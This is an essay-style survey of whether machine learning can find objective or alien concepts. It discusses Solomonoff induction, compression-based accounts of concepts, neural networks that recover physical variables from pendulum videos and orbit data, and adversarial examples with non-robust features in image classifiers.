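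Some scientists and journalists hope that machine learning will let data "speak for themselves". Andrews (2025), in *The Immortal Science of ML*, calls this the theory-free ideal and thinks it rests on a mistaken idea of objectivity. To generalise from many sunrises, a person must already count them as instances of the same thing, which takes a concept. The data also depend on theory, because someone decided what to measure, how often, and at what magnification.

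Andrews compares two uses of machine learning in biology. The first is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. Its designers built a great deal of biological knowledge into it. They gave it the known structures of related proteins. They also gave it comparisons of related sequences, because amino acids that change together over evolution may touch in the folded protein. During training, they penalised predictions that violated the geometry of chemical bonds.

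The second is a popular way of studying gene activity. Researchers measure thousands of genes in each of many cells, then use standard programs to reduce the measurements to a flat, coloured map, where they read clusters of dots as groups of similar cells. Supporters value the method because it seems to need little human input. Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested it on a shape they already knew. The map obscured the shape and showed groupings that were not there. Anyone who trusted the map could have mistaken these groupings for natural kinds discovered by an unprejudiced machine. Some concepts that look alien in other machines may also be by-products of a method.

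*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* warns people who study neural networks against the same hope. It argues that they cannot explain a network purely in its own terms, because they bring in their own theories when they frame the problem and again when they interpret what they find.

Andrews makes a good case that human theory shapes the machine learning that scientists use, but this doesn't show that every learner must start from human theory. The no-free-lunch theorems imply only that a learner needs some bias, which could be one that no human has ever held. The least parochial bias would be one that investigators anywhere had equal reason to adopt, and the usual candidate is a preference for simplicity.

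### Solomonoff induction

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a learner that considers every pattern a computer could produce and favours the simple ones. Sterkenburg notes in *Solomonoff Induction* (2026) that the learner's advocates present it as the universal method that machine learning textbooks say cannot exist.

The learner sees a string of 0s and 1s, called x, and predicts the next digit. In principle x could encode the readings of any instrument. Take a universal computer U of the kind that Turing described, whose programs are also strings of 0s and 1s. The learner gives x the weight

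M(x) = Σ 2^(−length(p)),

where the sum runs over every program p that makes U print a string beginning with x. Programs that differ only in useless digits at the end count once. A program ten digits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and each further digit halves the weight. The probability that the next digit is 1 is M(x1)/M(x), the share of the weight that belongs to programs which go on to print a 1.

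Suppose just three programs print 0000, and they are three, five and six digits long. Their weights are 8/64, 2/64 and 1/64. If the two shorter programs print 0 next and the longest prints 1, the learner gives 0 a probability of 10/11. If a 1 then appears, the learner discards the two shorter programs and uses only the longest to predict what follows. On a universal computer, infinitely many programs print any given string, but the arithmetic is the same.

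*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) derives the weights, which favor short programs, from treating all programs equally. Suppose every string of exactly 100 binary digits has the same weight. If a ten-digit program prints x, then so does every 100-digit string that begins with it. There are 2^90 such strings out of 2^100, a share of 1/2^10, which is the program's weight in the formula. The *Treatise* describes the resulting preference for simple hypotheses as "completely objective".

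But the length of a program depends on the computer that runs it. The length of the shortest program that prints x is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x). A thousand 9s in a row have a low complexity. A random thousand-digit number has a high one, because the program has to contain the number itself. For two universal computers U and V, the invariance theorem states that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c,

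where c is the same for every x. To prove it, write a program that makes U imitate V, and put it in front of any program for V. The combination runs on U and is longer only by the length of the imitator. The same trick works in the other direction, so c is the length of the longer imitator.

This constant can be enormous. For any string, someone could design a universal computer that prints it when given a single digit. The *Treatise* sets such machines aside as unnatural but concedes that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural". Neth describes "gruesome" machines, on which ten 0s followed by endless 1s take a shorter program than endless 0s. After seeing ten 0s, a learner using such a machine could expect a 1, which is the grue problem again. If a hypothesis takes 100 more digits on one machine than on another, its weight is 2^100 (more than 10^30) times smaller on the first machine.

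With enough data, the choice of machine stops mattering. Suppose the shortest program for the process that produces a record has K digits, so it starts with a weight of 2^(−K). Each time the learner gives the wrong digit a probability of at least one half, programs with at least half of the remaining weight are ruled out. The total weight starts at no more than 1 and never falls below the weight of the true program, so the learner can make at most K such mistakes, however long the record becomes.

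Solomonoff also proved a bound for processes that involve chance. If μ is the true process, the expected sum, over all steps, of the squared differences between the learner's probabilities and the true ones is at most K(μ) × ln 2. For a process with a 1,000-digit program, that is about 693. Because the sum is finite over infinitely many steps, the errors must shrink towards zero. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls this the key result that justifies using the method on long sequences of low complexity.

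None of this contradicts the no-free-lunch theorems. Most strings have no pattern, because there are far fewer short programs than long strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be produced by a program more than ten digits shorter than the string. Solomonoff's learner does poorly on patternless strings in order to do well on the rest. Sterkenburg points out that favoring computable patterns is still an assumption about the world, because nature might not follow one.

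Nobody could build this learner, because calculating M(x) requires knowing which programs ever print x. Some programs run for years before they print the next digit and others never print it, and Turing proved that no general procedure can tell them apart. We can keep running more programs for longer and adding the weight of each one that prints x, but we will never know how much weight is still missing.

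Every learner that we could build misses some pattern that another one would find. Sterkenburg shows this with a short version of an argument that Putnam published in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by calculating the predictor's prediction at each step and choosing a digit to which it gives a probability of no more than one half. A computer can produce this sequence, since these instructions amount to a program for it, but the predictor will never learn it.

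Neth adds that computable approximations to Solomonoff's learner do not always converge with each other, however much data they receive. The starting language may therefore matter forever for a learner we can run, even though it eventually stops mattering for the ideal learner, which nobody can run.

Neural networks may be approximations of this kind, since researchers have trained some on the output of random programs to imitate Solomonoff's learner. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) calculates how much error results from falling slightly short of the ideal. If a predictor's training loss is η bits above the best possible, its extra error is at most proportional to η on average. But in a single environment of complexity K, the extra error can be of the order of η × 2^K. If K is 30, a shortfall of a millionth of a bit could add around 1,000 to the total error. Two networks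 could therefore both be almost perfect on average and still make very different predictions in rare environments.

### Two programs for one lamp

Even a perfect predictor might not have the concepts we expect, because Solomonoff's bound on a learner's predictions doesn't determine which variables it uses to make them. For example, suppose a harbour lamp is dark for one second, lit for two and dark for one, then repeats, so that its record is 0110 0110 0110. One program predicts the lamp with a clock that repeatedly counts 0, 1, 2, 3, with the lamp lit on 1 and 2. Another program has no clock and predicts the opposite of what the lamp did two seconds ago. If it starts with 0 and 1, it produces the same record.

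The two programs will agree for as long as the lamp keeps to its pattern. One uses the concept of a position in a cycle and the other the concept of a delayed reversal, but no list of correct predictions would reveal which program uses which concept. An accident could reveal it. If a gull blocks the lamp for one of its lit seconds, the record will show a 0 instead of a 1, and two seconds later the program without a clock will make a mistake while the clock program will not. Researchers therefore have to look inside a machine or see what it does in unusual cases to find out which concepts it uses. Networks trained on planetary orbits, for instance, have predicted positions accurately without using anything like Newton's law of gravity.

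Solomonoff's learner predicts the lamp with a weighted sum of infinitely many predictions, including those from the clock and the reversal. So there may be no answer to which of the two is its concept.

A learner with no starting assumptions may not need a concept of "tree". A program could predict what happens in a forest by simulating every particle in it, without any variable that stood for a tree. People need the concept because they can't keep track of particles. When they see a trunk and a few branches, they can infer that there are roots underground and that there will be shade in summer. A predictor with unlimited memory and time would gain nothing from this shortcut. Solomonoff's weights depend only on the length of a program's code, so a short program would lose no weight even if it took longer than the age of the universe to run.

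People would have to work out for themselves which parts of the simulation are trees, but as with Edward's chess child, the difficulty would not come from alien concepts. The simulation's variables might be positions, masses and charges, which any physicist understands.

### Concepts as short descriptions

Any learner we could build has limited memory and time, so it needs shortcuts. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) tries to define good concepts without human judgement, by measuring how briefly a learner can describe its experience using them.

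Hu first requires that concepts and the experience they come from fit together, so that any one missing piece can be worked out from the others. Hu calls such a set a determination. The simplest example is a set of three binary digits chosen so that the number of 1s is even. If two of them are 1 and 0, the third must be 1. In Kolmogorov's terms, the shortest program that produces the missing piece from the others has a length close to zero. In a recording of two people talking at once, the pieces could be the whole recording and each of the two voices, because subtracting one voice from the recording leaves the other.

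Many arbitrary divisions pass this test too, such as splitting the same recording into its odd and even thousandths of a second. To rank the divisions, Hu uses "excess information", which is roughly the total length of the shortest descriptions of the parts, minus the length of the shortest description of the whole. If the whole recording takes 1,000 digits to describe and the two voices take 500 and 510, the excess is 10. The odd and even slices would each contain most of both voices, so they might take 900 digits each, and the excess would be 800. The voices are therefore the more natural parts, and the calculation doesn't use human judgments of what sounds natural.

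Concepts can also change as the learner gains experience. Hu's scheme assigns each new piece of experience to the concept that gives the shortest description of it. Ancient Greek astronomers, for example, had separate names for the morning star and the evening star. A single orbit of Venus describes both sets of sightings more briefly than two separate accounts do, so the two concepts merge.

Low excess is not enough to make a concept useful. A record of coin tosses has almost no excess wherever we cut it, and experience left in one piece has none at all. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity, so researchers use the lengths that actual compression programs achieve, which may be far from the shortest possible. The choice of computer also matters more for small concepts than for long records. It might change the length of a description by a few hundred digits, which hardly matters for a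 record of a million digits but may be more than the whole description of a small concept. The difference in length between the descriptions of green and grue could easily be smaller than that. Other researchers look instead for natural latents, variables that capture everything the parts of a system have in common and that a learner can recover from any one part.

Hu also considers what it takes to pass a concept from one mind to another. A few examples are enough to teach someone "avocado", because the learner lives in the same world and can fill in the rest. Teaching "horse" to people who have never seen one takes a much longer message about its anatomy, its behaviour and how it differs from other animals. The length of the message could therefore measure how foreign a concept is to a particular listener. Most of what Biederman and Shiffrar's novices needed to know about day-old chicks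 fitted on one sheet.

However, the listener also has to reconstruct the concept from the message, and Hu describes a tradeoff in which a shorter message requires more computation to reconstruct. A machine might be able to specify one of its concepts in a single page but leave us with a calculation that no person could finish.

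## Networks that learn physics from raw observations

Several research groups have trained neural networks on measurements or videos of physical systems without giving the networks concepts such as energy or force. These networks are the closest real counterparts to the objective learner, though their designers still choose the data and the architecture. In the simplest cases, researchers have been able to interpret what the network learned, and it was usually a concept already in physics textbooks.

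### SciNet

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) built SciNet, a neural network that imitates the way a physicist summarises data. If a ball rolls at a constant speed, a physicist can reduce many measurements of its position to a starting point and a speed, and use those two numbers alone to predict where the ball will be at any later time.

SciNet's encoder turns the observations into a handful of numbers, called the bottleneck. A decoder receives those numbers together with a question, such as a time, and produces an answer. The decoder doesn't receive the original observations, so any information it uses from them has to pass through the bottleneck. Training compares the answer with the correct one and adjusts the encoder and decoder together. It also penalises the network for storing more in the bottleneck than it needs, and for storing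 overlapping information in different neurons.

In one test, SciNet was given 50 positions of a simulated pendulum that gradually loses its swing, and it predicted the pendulum's position at a later time. The pendulums differed only in their damping and in the strength of the force pulling them back to the centre. After training, one of SciNet's three bottleneck neurons tracked the damping, another tracked the strength of the force, and the third stayed almost constant. The predictions were off by less than 2 per cent of the starting swing. In another test, on collisions, SciNet's single bottleneck neuron tracked total angular momentum, which the collision doesn't change.

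In its best-known test, SciNet received the angles of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth and had to predict them week by week. The training data came from 3,665 simulated weekly observations covering the lifetime of Copernicus, who proposed that the planets go round the Sun. The bottleneck had two neurons, and each week the network could only add a fixed amount to each neuron's value. SciNet's predictions were off by less than 0.4 per cent of a full circle, or about a degree and a half. The two neurons stored mixtures of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the Sun, although the training data contained only angles seen from Earth.

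The rule about adding a fixed amount explains much of this result. Seen from Earth, Mars usually drifts one way against the stars, but every two years or so it turns back for several weeks, so no fixed weekly amount describes its motion. Seen from the Sun, with the simulation's circular orbits, Earth advances about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars about 3.7. The sum of the two angles also grows steadily, by 10.6 degrees a week, so mixtures satisfy the rule as well as the separate angles do. Iten and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have to choose what makes a representation good, and that it is not a property of the physical system.

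Still, non-human investigators might also prefer quantities that change simply. Given that preference but no knowledge of astronomy, SciNet found variables that people could interpret. But people could interpret them partly because they already had the angles measured from the Sun for comparison. Iten and colleagues expect that more complex systems may lead to entirely new representations, and that it will be hard to get physical insight from these representations.

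### Four variables for a double pendulum

A double pendulum has two arms, the second hanging from the end of the first. Its motion is chaotic, but physicists can describe its state at any moment by the angle of each arm and the speed at which each angle changes, four numbers in all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, tried to recover such numbers from video alone. Each frame contained 49,152 values, one for each colour of each pixel.

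The researchers first trained a network to predict the next two frames from two consecutive frames, using a fairly narrow layer in the middle. Training failed when they narrowed that layer to just four numbers, so they used another method to estimate how many numbers the system needed. The layer's activations for each pair of frames can be treated as a point in space. If the points lie along a line, doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours inside it. If they lie on a sheet, the number quadruples, and if they fill four dimensions, it grows 16-fold. The researchers could therefore estimate the number of independent variables from how quickly the number of neighbours grew. Finally, they trained another network to compress the layer's activations into that many numbers and reconstruct the activations from them.

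The program estimated that the double pendulum has 4.7 state variables, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), where the team worked. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number, which gave the correct answer of four. They rounded this way because positions and velocities come in pairs, a fact from human physics that the network did not have.

Two of the four variables loosely matched the angles of the arms. The team compared the other two with velocities, energies and combinations of known quantities, but nothing matched perfectly. Chen said they did not yet understand "the mathematical language it is speaking". When the researchers restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different. Hod Lipson, who led the laboratory, wondered whether intelligent aliens might also describe the universe using different laws from ours.

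### Old variables in disguise

A variable that nobody can read may still contain nothing new. The state of a simple pendulum consists of its angle, θ, and the rate at which the angle changes, ω. Suppose a network stores two other numbers instead:

u = θ + ω and v = θ − ω,

with angles in radians and time in seconds. The network has lost no information, because θ is half of u + v, and ω is half of u − v. Without friction, ω changes at the rate −k sin θ, where k depends on gravity and the pendulum's length. In the new variables, the law of motion becomes

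rate of change of u = (u − v)/2 − k sin((u + v)/2),

rate of change of v = (u − v)/2 + k sin((u + v)/2).

These equations predict every swing exactly as well as the usual ones. But someone who looks at u alone will struggle to say what it stands for. When u is 0.8, the angle could be 0.3 and the velocity 0.5, or the angle 0.7 and the velocity 0.1. A graph of u against the angle would show a loose match, much like the one the Columbia team found. The network could also replace u with u + v³, which would be harder to recognise and just as easy to undo.

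The same freedom exists in any system. Martini, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2026), in *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics*, point out that any smooth, reversible change of variables preserves the predictive information. Two networks that have learned the right dynamics, or two runs of the same network, may therefore have very different internal representations.

An alternative set of variables must be convertible back into the original set. Chen and colleagues suggest the pendulum's kinetic and potential energy as an alternative to angle and velocity, but these two numbers are the same whether the pendulum is left or right of centre and whether it is rising or falling, so the angle and velocity can't be recovered from them alone.

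The program's variables for the double pendulum are better explained as familiar quantities in an unfamiliar form than as physics unknown to humans. The angles and angular velocities of the two arms already determine how the pendulum will move, so any variable that describes its motion must be a function of those four numbers. Chen and colleagues also trained a small network to estimate these quantities from all four of the program's variables together. Its typical error was about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees per second for the velocities. These errors are large enough that some information may have been lost or badly scrambled, but the program's variables clearly encoded the familiar quantities.

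However, a function of known variables can still be a new concept. The energy of a pendulum is a function of its angle and velocity, but physicists count it as a discovery because it stays nearly constant while they change, and because the same idea applies to springs, planets and gases. Researchers can therefore test whether a strange variable is more than a scrambled mixture of known ones by checking whether it makes the law of motion simpler and whether it is useful in other systems.

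*Pixel2Phys* (2026) favors simplicity by searching for the variables and their equation of motion at the same time, since badly chosen variables give a long or inaccurate equation, as u and v begin to do above. The method builds its equations from a library of functions that people have chosen, such as polynomials and sines. A law that was short only in some other mathematical language would be long when written with these functions, just as the definition of green is long for people who grew up with "grue" and "bleen".

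Restarting the program also helps to show which of its results reflect the world and not the learner. The Columbia team's variables changed with the network's random starting weights, but the number of variables stayed at four. An objective picture should leave out anything that depends on accidents of the learner's history, such as those weights. By the standard of the absolute conception, the objective part of what the program found was therefore the part people already understood, and the unreadable part was largely a product of the random start.

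### What later networks found

Martini and colleagues trained a network on the Columbia team's 1,200 one-second videos of a single pendulum, shrunk to 28 by 28 grey pixels. The network turned short runs of frames into a few numbers. It was trained so that the numbers for one moment helped to pick out the numbers for the next, and it did not have to redraw the video. The predictive score stopped improving beyond two numbers and two frames. Two frames are needed because a single frame shows the pendulum's angle but not how fast the angle is changing.

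When Martini and colleagues plotted the two numbers on a plane, the direction from the centre followed the pendulum's angle and the distance from the centre followed its velocity. The training did not require this readable layout, and they describe it as unexpected. However, they built in the assumption that a system changes only a little from one frame to the next, and they reported the best of ten runs for each setting.

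Larger networks trained on video for other purposes are less likely to lay out physical variables in a readable way. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) finds that networks trained to fill in missing parts of videos spread information about motion over many dimensions. It concludes that compact, interpretable variables are "not guaranteed" and depend on the training data and the task.

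Methods for counting variables have become more accurate on systems where the correct number is known. *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026) found about two variables for the single pendulum and about four for the double pendulum, using the same set of videos. In *LyTimeT*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) got 4.02 for the double pendulum, compared with 3.52 when they reran the Columbia method.

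The variable counts are much less certain for unfamiliar systems. The Columbia program found 8 variables in a lava lamp and 24 in the flames of a fireplace. Yu and colleagues also found about 24 in the flames, but their rerun of the Columbia method found only about 10, and they had no independent answer to compare with. They choose the most meaningful variables by how well they correlate with quantities physicists have already measured, so they would miss a truly new one. As of 2026, networks have recovered readable variables where people already knew the physics. The flames are a better place to look for new concepts, but researchers have not settled how many variables they involve or explained what those variables are.

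### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

A network can predict accurately without using any one set of concepts consistently. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million weights and learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. On new solar systems its R² was above 0.9999. (R² is a score on which 1 is a perfect fit and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.)

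They then trained the network a little further to predict the force of gravity on a planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the two masses multiplied together and divided by the square of the distance between them. A network that had been using this law to predict orbits should have learned the task quickly, but this one predicted the forces poorly. The researchers also used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's predictions. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all of them nonsensical, and three did not include distance. It found Newton's law every time when they applied it to a model that had the true masses, positions and velocities.

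Those formulas change from one sample to the next, so they should not be read as an alien theory of gravity. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it has a collection of rules of thumb, each suited to a particular task. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello, which had kept just enough information about the board to predict the next move. When asked to reconstruct the board, these networks often got it wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one.

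Still, the formulas describe what the network did after the extra training on forces, not how it had predicted orbits so well before. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found part of the answer in how positions were fed to the network by Vafa's team, which had divided each axis of space into 7,000 bins. The team treated each bin as a separate symbol, like a word, so the network began training with no information about which bins were neighbours. Even after training, its internal map of space was so distorted that a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud, and the network lacked the reliable distances it would need to calculate an inverse-square force.

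Liu and colleagues gave new transformers the positions as ordinary numbers, and added small random errors to them during training to make the networks more robust. In simulations of a single planet, they also varied how many past positions the network received. When it received the last 100, they could read the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse from its activations with an R² of about 0.998, but the R² for the force was only about 0.9. When it received just the last two, the R² for the force rose to about 0.999, and they could read the ellipse less well. Two positions give a location and a velocity, which are enough to calculate the next position using Newton's law.

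So how much of the past the designers showed the network largely determined whether it used Newton's concept or that of Johannes Kepler, who had described orbits as ellipses several decades earlier. The networks shown more of the past also predicted better, because fitting a whole ellipse is less sensitive to small errors, so a learner judged only by its predictions would have had reason to prefer Kepler's concept.

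Both concepts are familiar, but the method could hardly have revealed an unfamiliar one. Liu and colleagues trained one simple readout to detect force and another to detect the dimensions of an ellipse, and they acknowledge that researchers have to know what they are looking for. If the network had also used a quantity that no physicist has thought of, neither readout would have detected it.

### Do AI scientists agree?

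In *Do Two AI Scientists Agree?* (2025), Fu, Liu and Tegmark asked whether networks trained on the same physics would learn the same theory. The networks had to predict accelerations from positions and velocities, not raw video. For each physical system, a network learned a function S of position and velocity. It then combined up to 172 expressions, built from S, its rates of change and the coordinates, into a single law that had to work for every system it had been trained on.

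Physicists have two well-known theories of this form. In a Hamiltonian theory, S is the kinetic energy plus the potential energy. In a Lagrangian theory, S is usually the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. On simple systems (a weight on a spring or a pendulum), more than 90 per cent of the networks learned something closer to a Hamiltonian theory than a Lagrangian one. On harder systems, they shifted towards a Lagrangian theory. For the double pendulum, the Lagrangian theory fitted the network's computation with an R² of 0.97, compared with 0.73 for the Hamiltonian.

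The networks were much less orderly inside than this suggests. For a mass on a spring, the correct law is simply that the acceleration equals the position with its sign reversed. One network made substantial use of 42 of its weights to express this. Most of the terms were strongly correlated, so the network was representing a few quantities in many ways. Across 50 networks with different starting weights, the individual terms varied a great deal, but the main pattern in their activity was nearly the same. Someone comparing only the weights might have concluded that the networks had learned 50 different theories.

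This agreement is real, but the study's design favored it. Fu and colleagues chose the 172 expressions with these two theories in mind. They also sorted the networks by whether kinetic and potential energy entered S with the same sign or opposite signs, a test that cannot identify a third kind of theory. Even the shift between the theories has an ordinary explanation, since Lagrangians work directly with the kind of coordinates the networks received, while Hamiltonians need momentum. The study therefore shows that learners with the same ingredients tend to converge. Different runs of the Columbia program, which had far fewer restrictions, agreed only on the number of variables.

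### Gravity in hundreds of pages

A thought experiment by Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, anticipated much of this work. They imagine that Isaac Newton could not work out the law of gravity but had machine learning and astronomical data. He trains a network on the planets and moons, then looks for what its internal states have in common. The Hookers doubt that he would find the inverse-square law. They think he would more likely find a tangle of numerical relationships that took hundreds of pages to print, a version of gravity that the machine could use but he could not.

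The Hookers then imagine a Martian who is comfortable with the hundreds of pages, and ask whether the Martian has an interpretable theory. If "interpretable" means convenient for creatures with our senses and habits, interpretability is a fact about us rather than the theory. They leave open whether any standard applies to every species.

Experiments since then suggest that Newton's chances would depend on how he built his network. Vafa's network would not have given him even a long theory of gravity, because it contained no single theory. He could have extracted the force from one of Liu's networks with a simple readout, but only if he had already thought to look for a force.

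The example also makes the Martian's concept seem stranger than it is. If the hundreds of pages describe gravity, they are equivalent to a law that fits on one line. People who knew that law could predict whatever the Martian predicted, with much less work, so the Martian's concept would be an inconvenient version of a human one. To find a concept that people could not grasp, we would need a case where the hundreds of pages had no short equivalent.

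The physicist Matthew Schwartz (2022) thinks particle physics already offers such cases. In *Should artificial intelligence be interpretable to humans?*, he discusses the top quark, which decays almost at once into a spray of other particles. Physicists traditionally recognise it by a few signs, such as evidence within the spray of a W boson, another short-lived particle. Networks trained on simulated collisions do significantly better. Researchers can extract some simple measurements from a network that account for part of its success, but the network always does better than those measurements alone. Schwartz argues that the network's real power lies in the part of its success they don't explain, which he expects to grow.

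Schwartz also suggests that machines may use concepts even more powerful than symmetry, one of the central ideas of modern physics, and that people may never be able to understand these concepts. Mario Krenn and colleagues had proposed that a machine that understands something should be able to pass that understanding on to a person. Schwartz replies that nobody expects to teach calculus to a cat. He also compares the number of connections in animal brains with the number of weights in language models, a number that was growing about tenfold each year in 2022.

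The size comparison is weak evidence about concepts. Vafa's network had 109 million weights and still handled gravity worse than a formula with two masses and a distance. The remaining gap in the top-quark case is more interesting, but it could arise without any concept that people lack. A network might add up thousands of small clues about the energies and directions of particles, each understandable to a physicist. No short list of measurements would then match the network's performance, and the obstacle would be complexity, the third degree of inaccessibility.

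Researchers could test this by adding more measurements to the list. If the gap kept shrinking as they added familiar quantities, the network's advantage would lie in how many quantities it could combine. If the gap stopped shrinking before it closed, the data would contain some pattern that the list had missed, and physicists could then try to learn it from examples. Schwartz's conclusion would also require evidence that they could not learn it however long they tried.

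## Image classifiers that use patterns people cannot see

An image classifier is a neural network that sorts pictures into categories such as dogs, frogs and ships. Good classifiers agree with people about nearly all ordinary photographs, but adversarial examples show that they often rely on different things from people. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered to make a classifier get it wrong, usually so slightly that people can't see the change. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) reproduces a famous one. Researchers altered a photograph of a panda by adding a pattern too faint for people to see, and a classifier then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3 per cent confidence.

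An alteration designed to make one network mislabel a picture often worked on other networks with different designs and training data, and even produced the same wrong label. Researchers had at first blamed faults in particular networks, which might have memorised random details of their training pictures, but unrelated faults would be unlikely to produce the same mistakes.

### Training on the wrong labels

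*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the alterations work because they change patterns that help to identify ordinary photographs. The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled so that its average is zero. Suppose the two categories are dogs, with *y* = +1, and cats, with *y* = −1. A feature is useful if the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero, meaning that it tends to be positive for dogs and negative for cats. It is robust if that average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change to every image. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

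A feature can be useful but not robust. Suppose that 1,000 colour values, scattered across a photograph, are on average one unit higher for dogs than for cats, on a scale from 0 to 255. If each value also varies at random by about 20 units from picture to picture, any one of them is nearly useless for telling dogs from cats. But much of the random variation cancels out when all 1,000 are added together, and the sum would distinguish dogs from cats correctly about 79 per cent of the time. If an adversary lowered each value by one unit, the sum for a typical dog would become the sum for a typical cat, and nobody could see the change in the picture.

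To test whether real classifiers use such patterns, Ilyas and colleagues started with CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, and a network already trained to classify them. For each training photograph, they picked a new category at random, altered the photograph slightly until the network put it in that category, and changed the label to match. A picture that still looks like a dog to people might now be labeled "ship". They then trained a new network from scratch on the altered pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels.

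The new network scored 63.3 per cent, compared with 95.3 per cent for a network trained on the original pictures. If the alterations had been meaningless, it should have scored about 10 per cent, the same as guessing. It had learned to recognise ordinary ships from pictures in which people would see dogs and frogs. On Restricted ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, the new network scored 87.9 per cent and the one trained on the originals scored 96.6 per cent.

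The alterations might have added a trace of something visible, such as the outline of a ship, and Gabriel Goh found that such leakage could account for a small part of the accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which they changed the labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog, for instance, was labelled a frog. A network that relied on the visible parts of these pictures would call every ordinary dog a frog. Networks trained on these pictures still scored 43.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 64.4 per cent on Restricted ImageNet.

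Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) reproduced the result on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, and Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) extended it to medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. Mouton and colleagues trained networks on altered and relabelled images. These networks scored 59 per cent on ordinary tissue slides, where guessing would give 11 per cent, and 82 per cent at detecting pneumonia in chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50 per cent.

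### Properties of the world or artefacts?

Ilyas and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples are "a fundamentally *human* phenomenon". A classifier learns to use whatever predicts the label, so there is no reason for it to favor ears and tails over a faint pattern that predicts the label equally well. Even whether a change to an image counts as small depends on what people would notice. On this view, a learner without human eyes would be right to use these patterns, and people who call its classifications mistakes are judging them by human eyesight.

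Buckner accepts that the patterns are predictive but doubts that this makes them real properties of the things in the pictures. They could instead be artefacts, which carry information about a scene without being part of it. A lens flare in a photograph is a reliable sign of a bright light and shows roughly where it is, but its shape depends on the lens as much as on the light, and the glowing discs in the photograph are not objects in the scene. Buckner's own example is a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly set off his visual migraines. The jagged shimmer he saw was an excellent sign that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day, but it was not part of the forest.

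He also warns against calling a pattern an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour-detecting cell in their eyes, so plumage that looks dull to us may have striking contrasts for them. A biologist who ignored these contrasts would miss part of why birds choose the mates they do. The philosopher W. V. Quine suggested that evolution gave people a sense of similarity that favours green over grue because it helped their ancestors survive. Buckner points out that this doesn't rule out other starting points, and that networks may have found one.

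He suggests two ways to tell real properties from artefacts. One is to check whether very different methods find the same pattern. The other is to intervene, since changing a real property should change other things in the world, whereas treating Buckner's migraine would not change the forest.

The patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found work well across networks that differ only in design. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) varied the kind of training instead. They trained some networks to predict labels, some to match two altered versions of the same photograph, some to fill in hidden patches, and some to remove random noise. Each kind was trained separately on images containing mainly robust patterns and on images containing mainly non-robust ones. Li and colleagues had extracted both sets of patterns from networks trained on labels. They then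 tested how well a simple readout could classify photographs from what each network had learned, and divided its score by the score after the same training on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest result across the four kinds of training was 0.791 for the robust patterns and 0.307 for the non-robust ones.

Li and colleagues call the non-robust patterns shortcuts that work for one kind of training. Their result doesn't show that the patterns are absent from the photographs, because a network trained to fill in hidden patches gains almost nothing from a pattern that barely changes any pixel, however well the pattern predicts people's labels. But an objective learner would not start with those labels either. If it modelled the world for some other purpose, it might also gain little from these patterns.

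The patterns also become less useful when conditions change. Mouton and colleagues compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, which are trained on altered images so that they rely mainly on robust features. On the tissue slides, the ordinary network was more accurate, at 89 per cent against 76. When the researchers degraded the images in ways such as blur, noise and compression, the ordinary network's accuracy fell to 25 per cent, while the adversarially trained network's fell only to 46. Real scanners may not degrade images in these ways. But the absolute conception is supposed to keep what different investigators could all find with different instruments. By that standard, a pattern that is useful only in images from one source is less objective than the shape of a cell, even if it improves a classifier's score.

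### What the alterations contain

Some alterations exploit accidents of one network rather than patterns in the data. Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a network from different random starts and checked whether altered images also changed the copies' classifications. With changes of up to 3 units in 255, about 40 per cent of the alterations that made the original network misclassify an image had little effect on the copies. With changes of up to 8 units, this fell to 0.2 per cent. When the researchers designed alterations not to carry over to other copies, ordinary rotations, crops and shifts of colour restored the right answer in about 86 per cent of cases. These alterations are like the variables of the Columbia pendulum program that changed whenever researchers restarted it.

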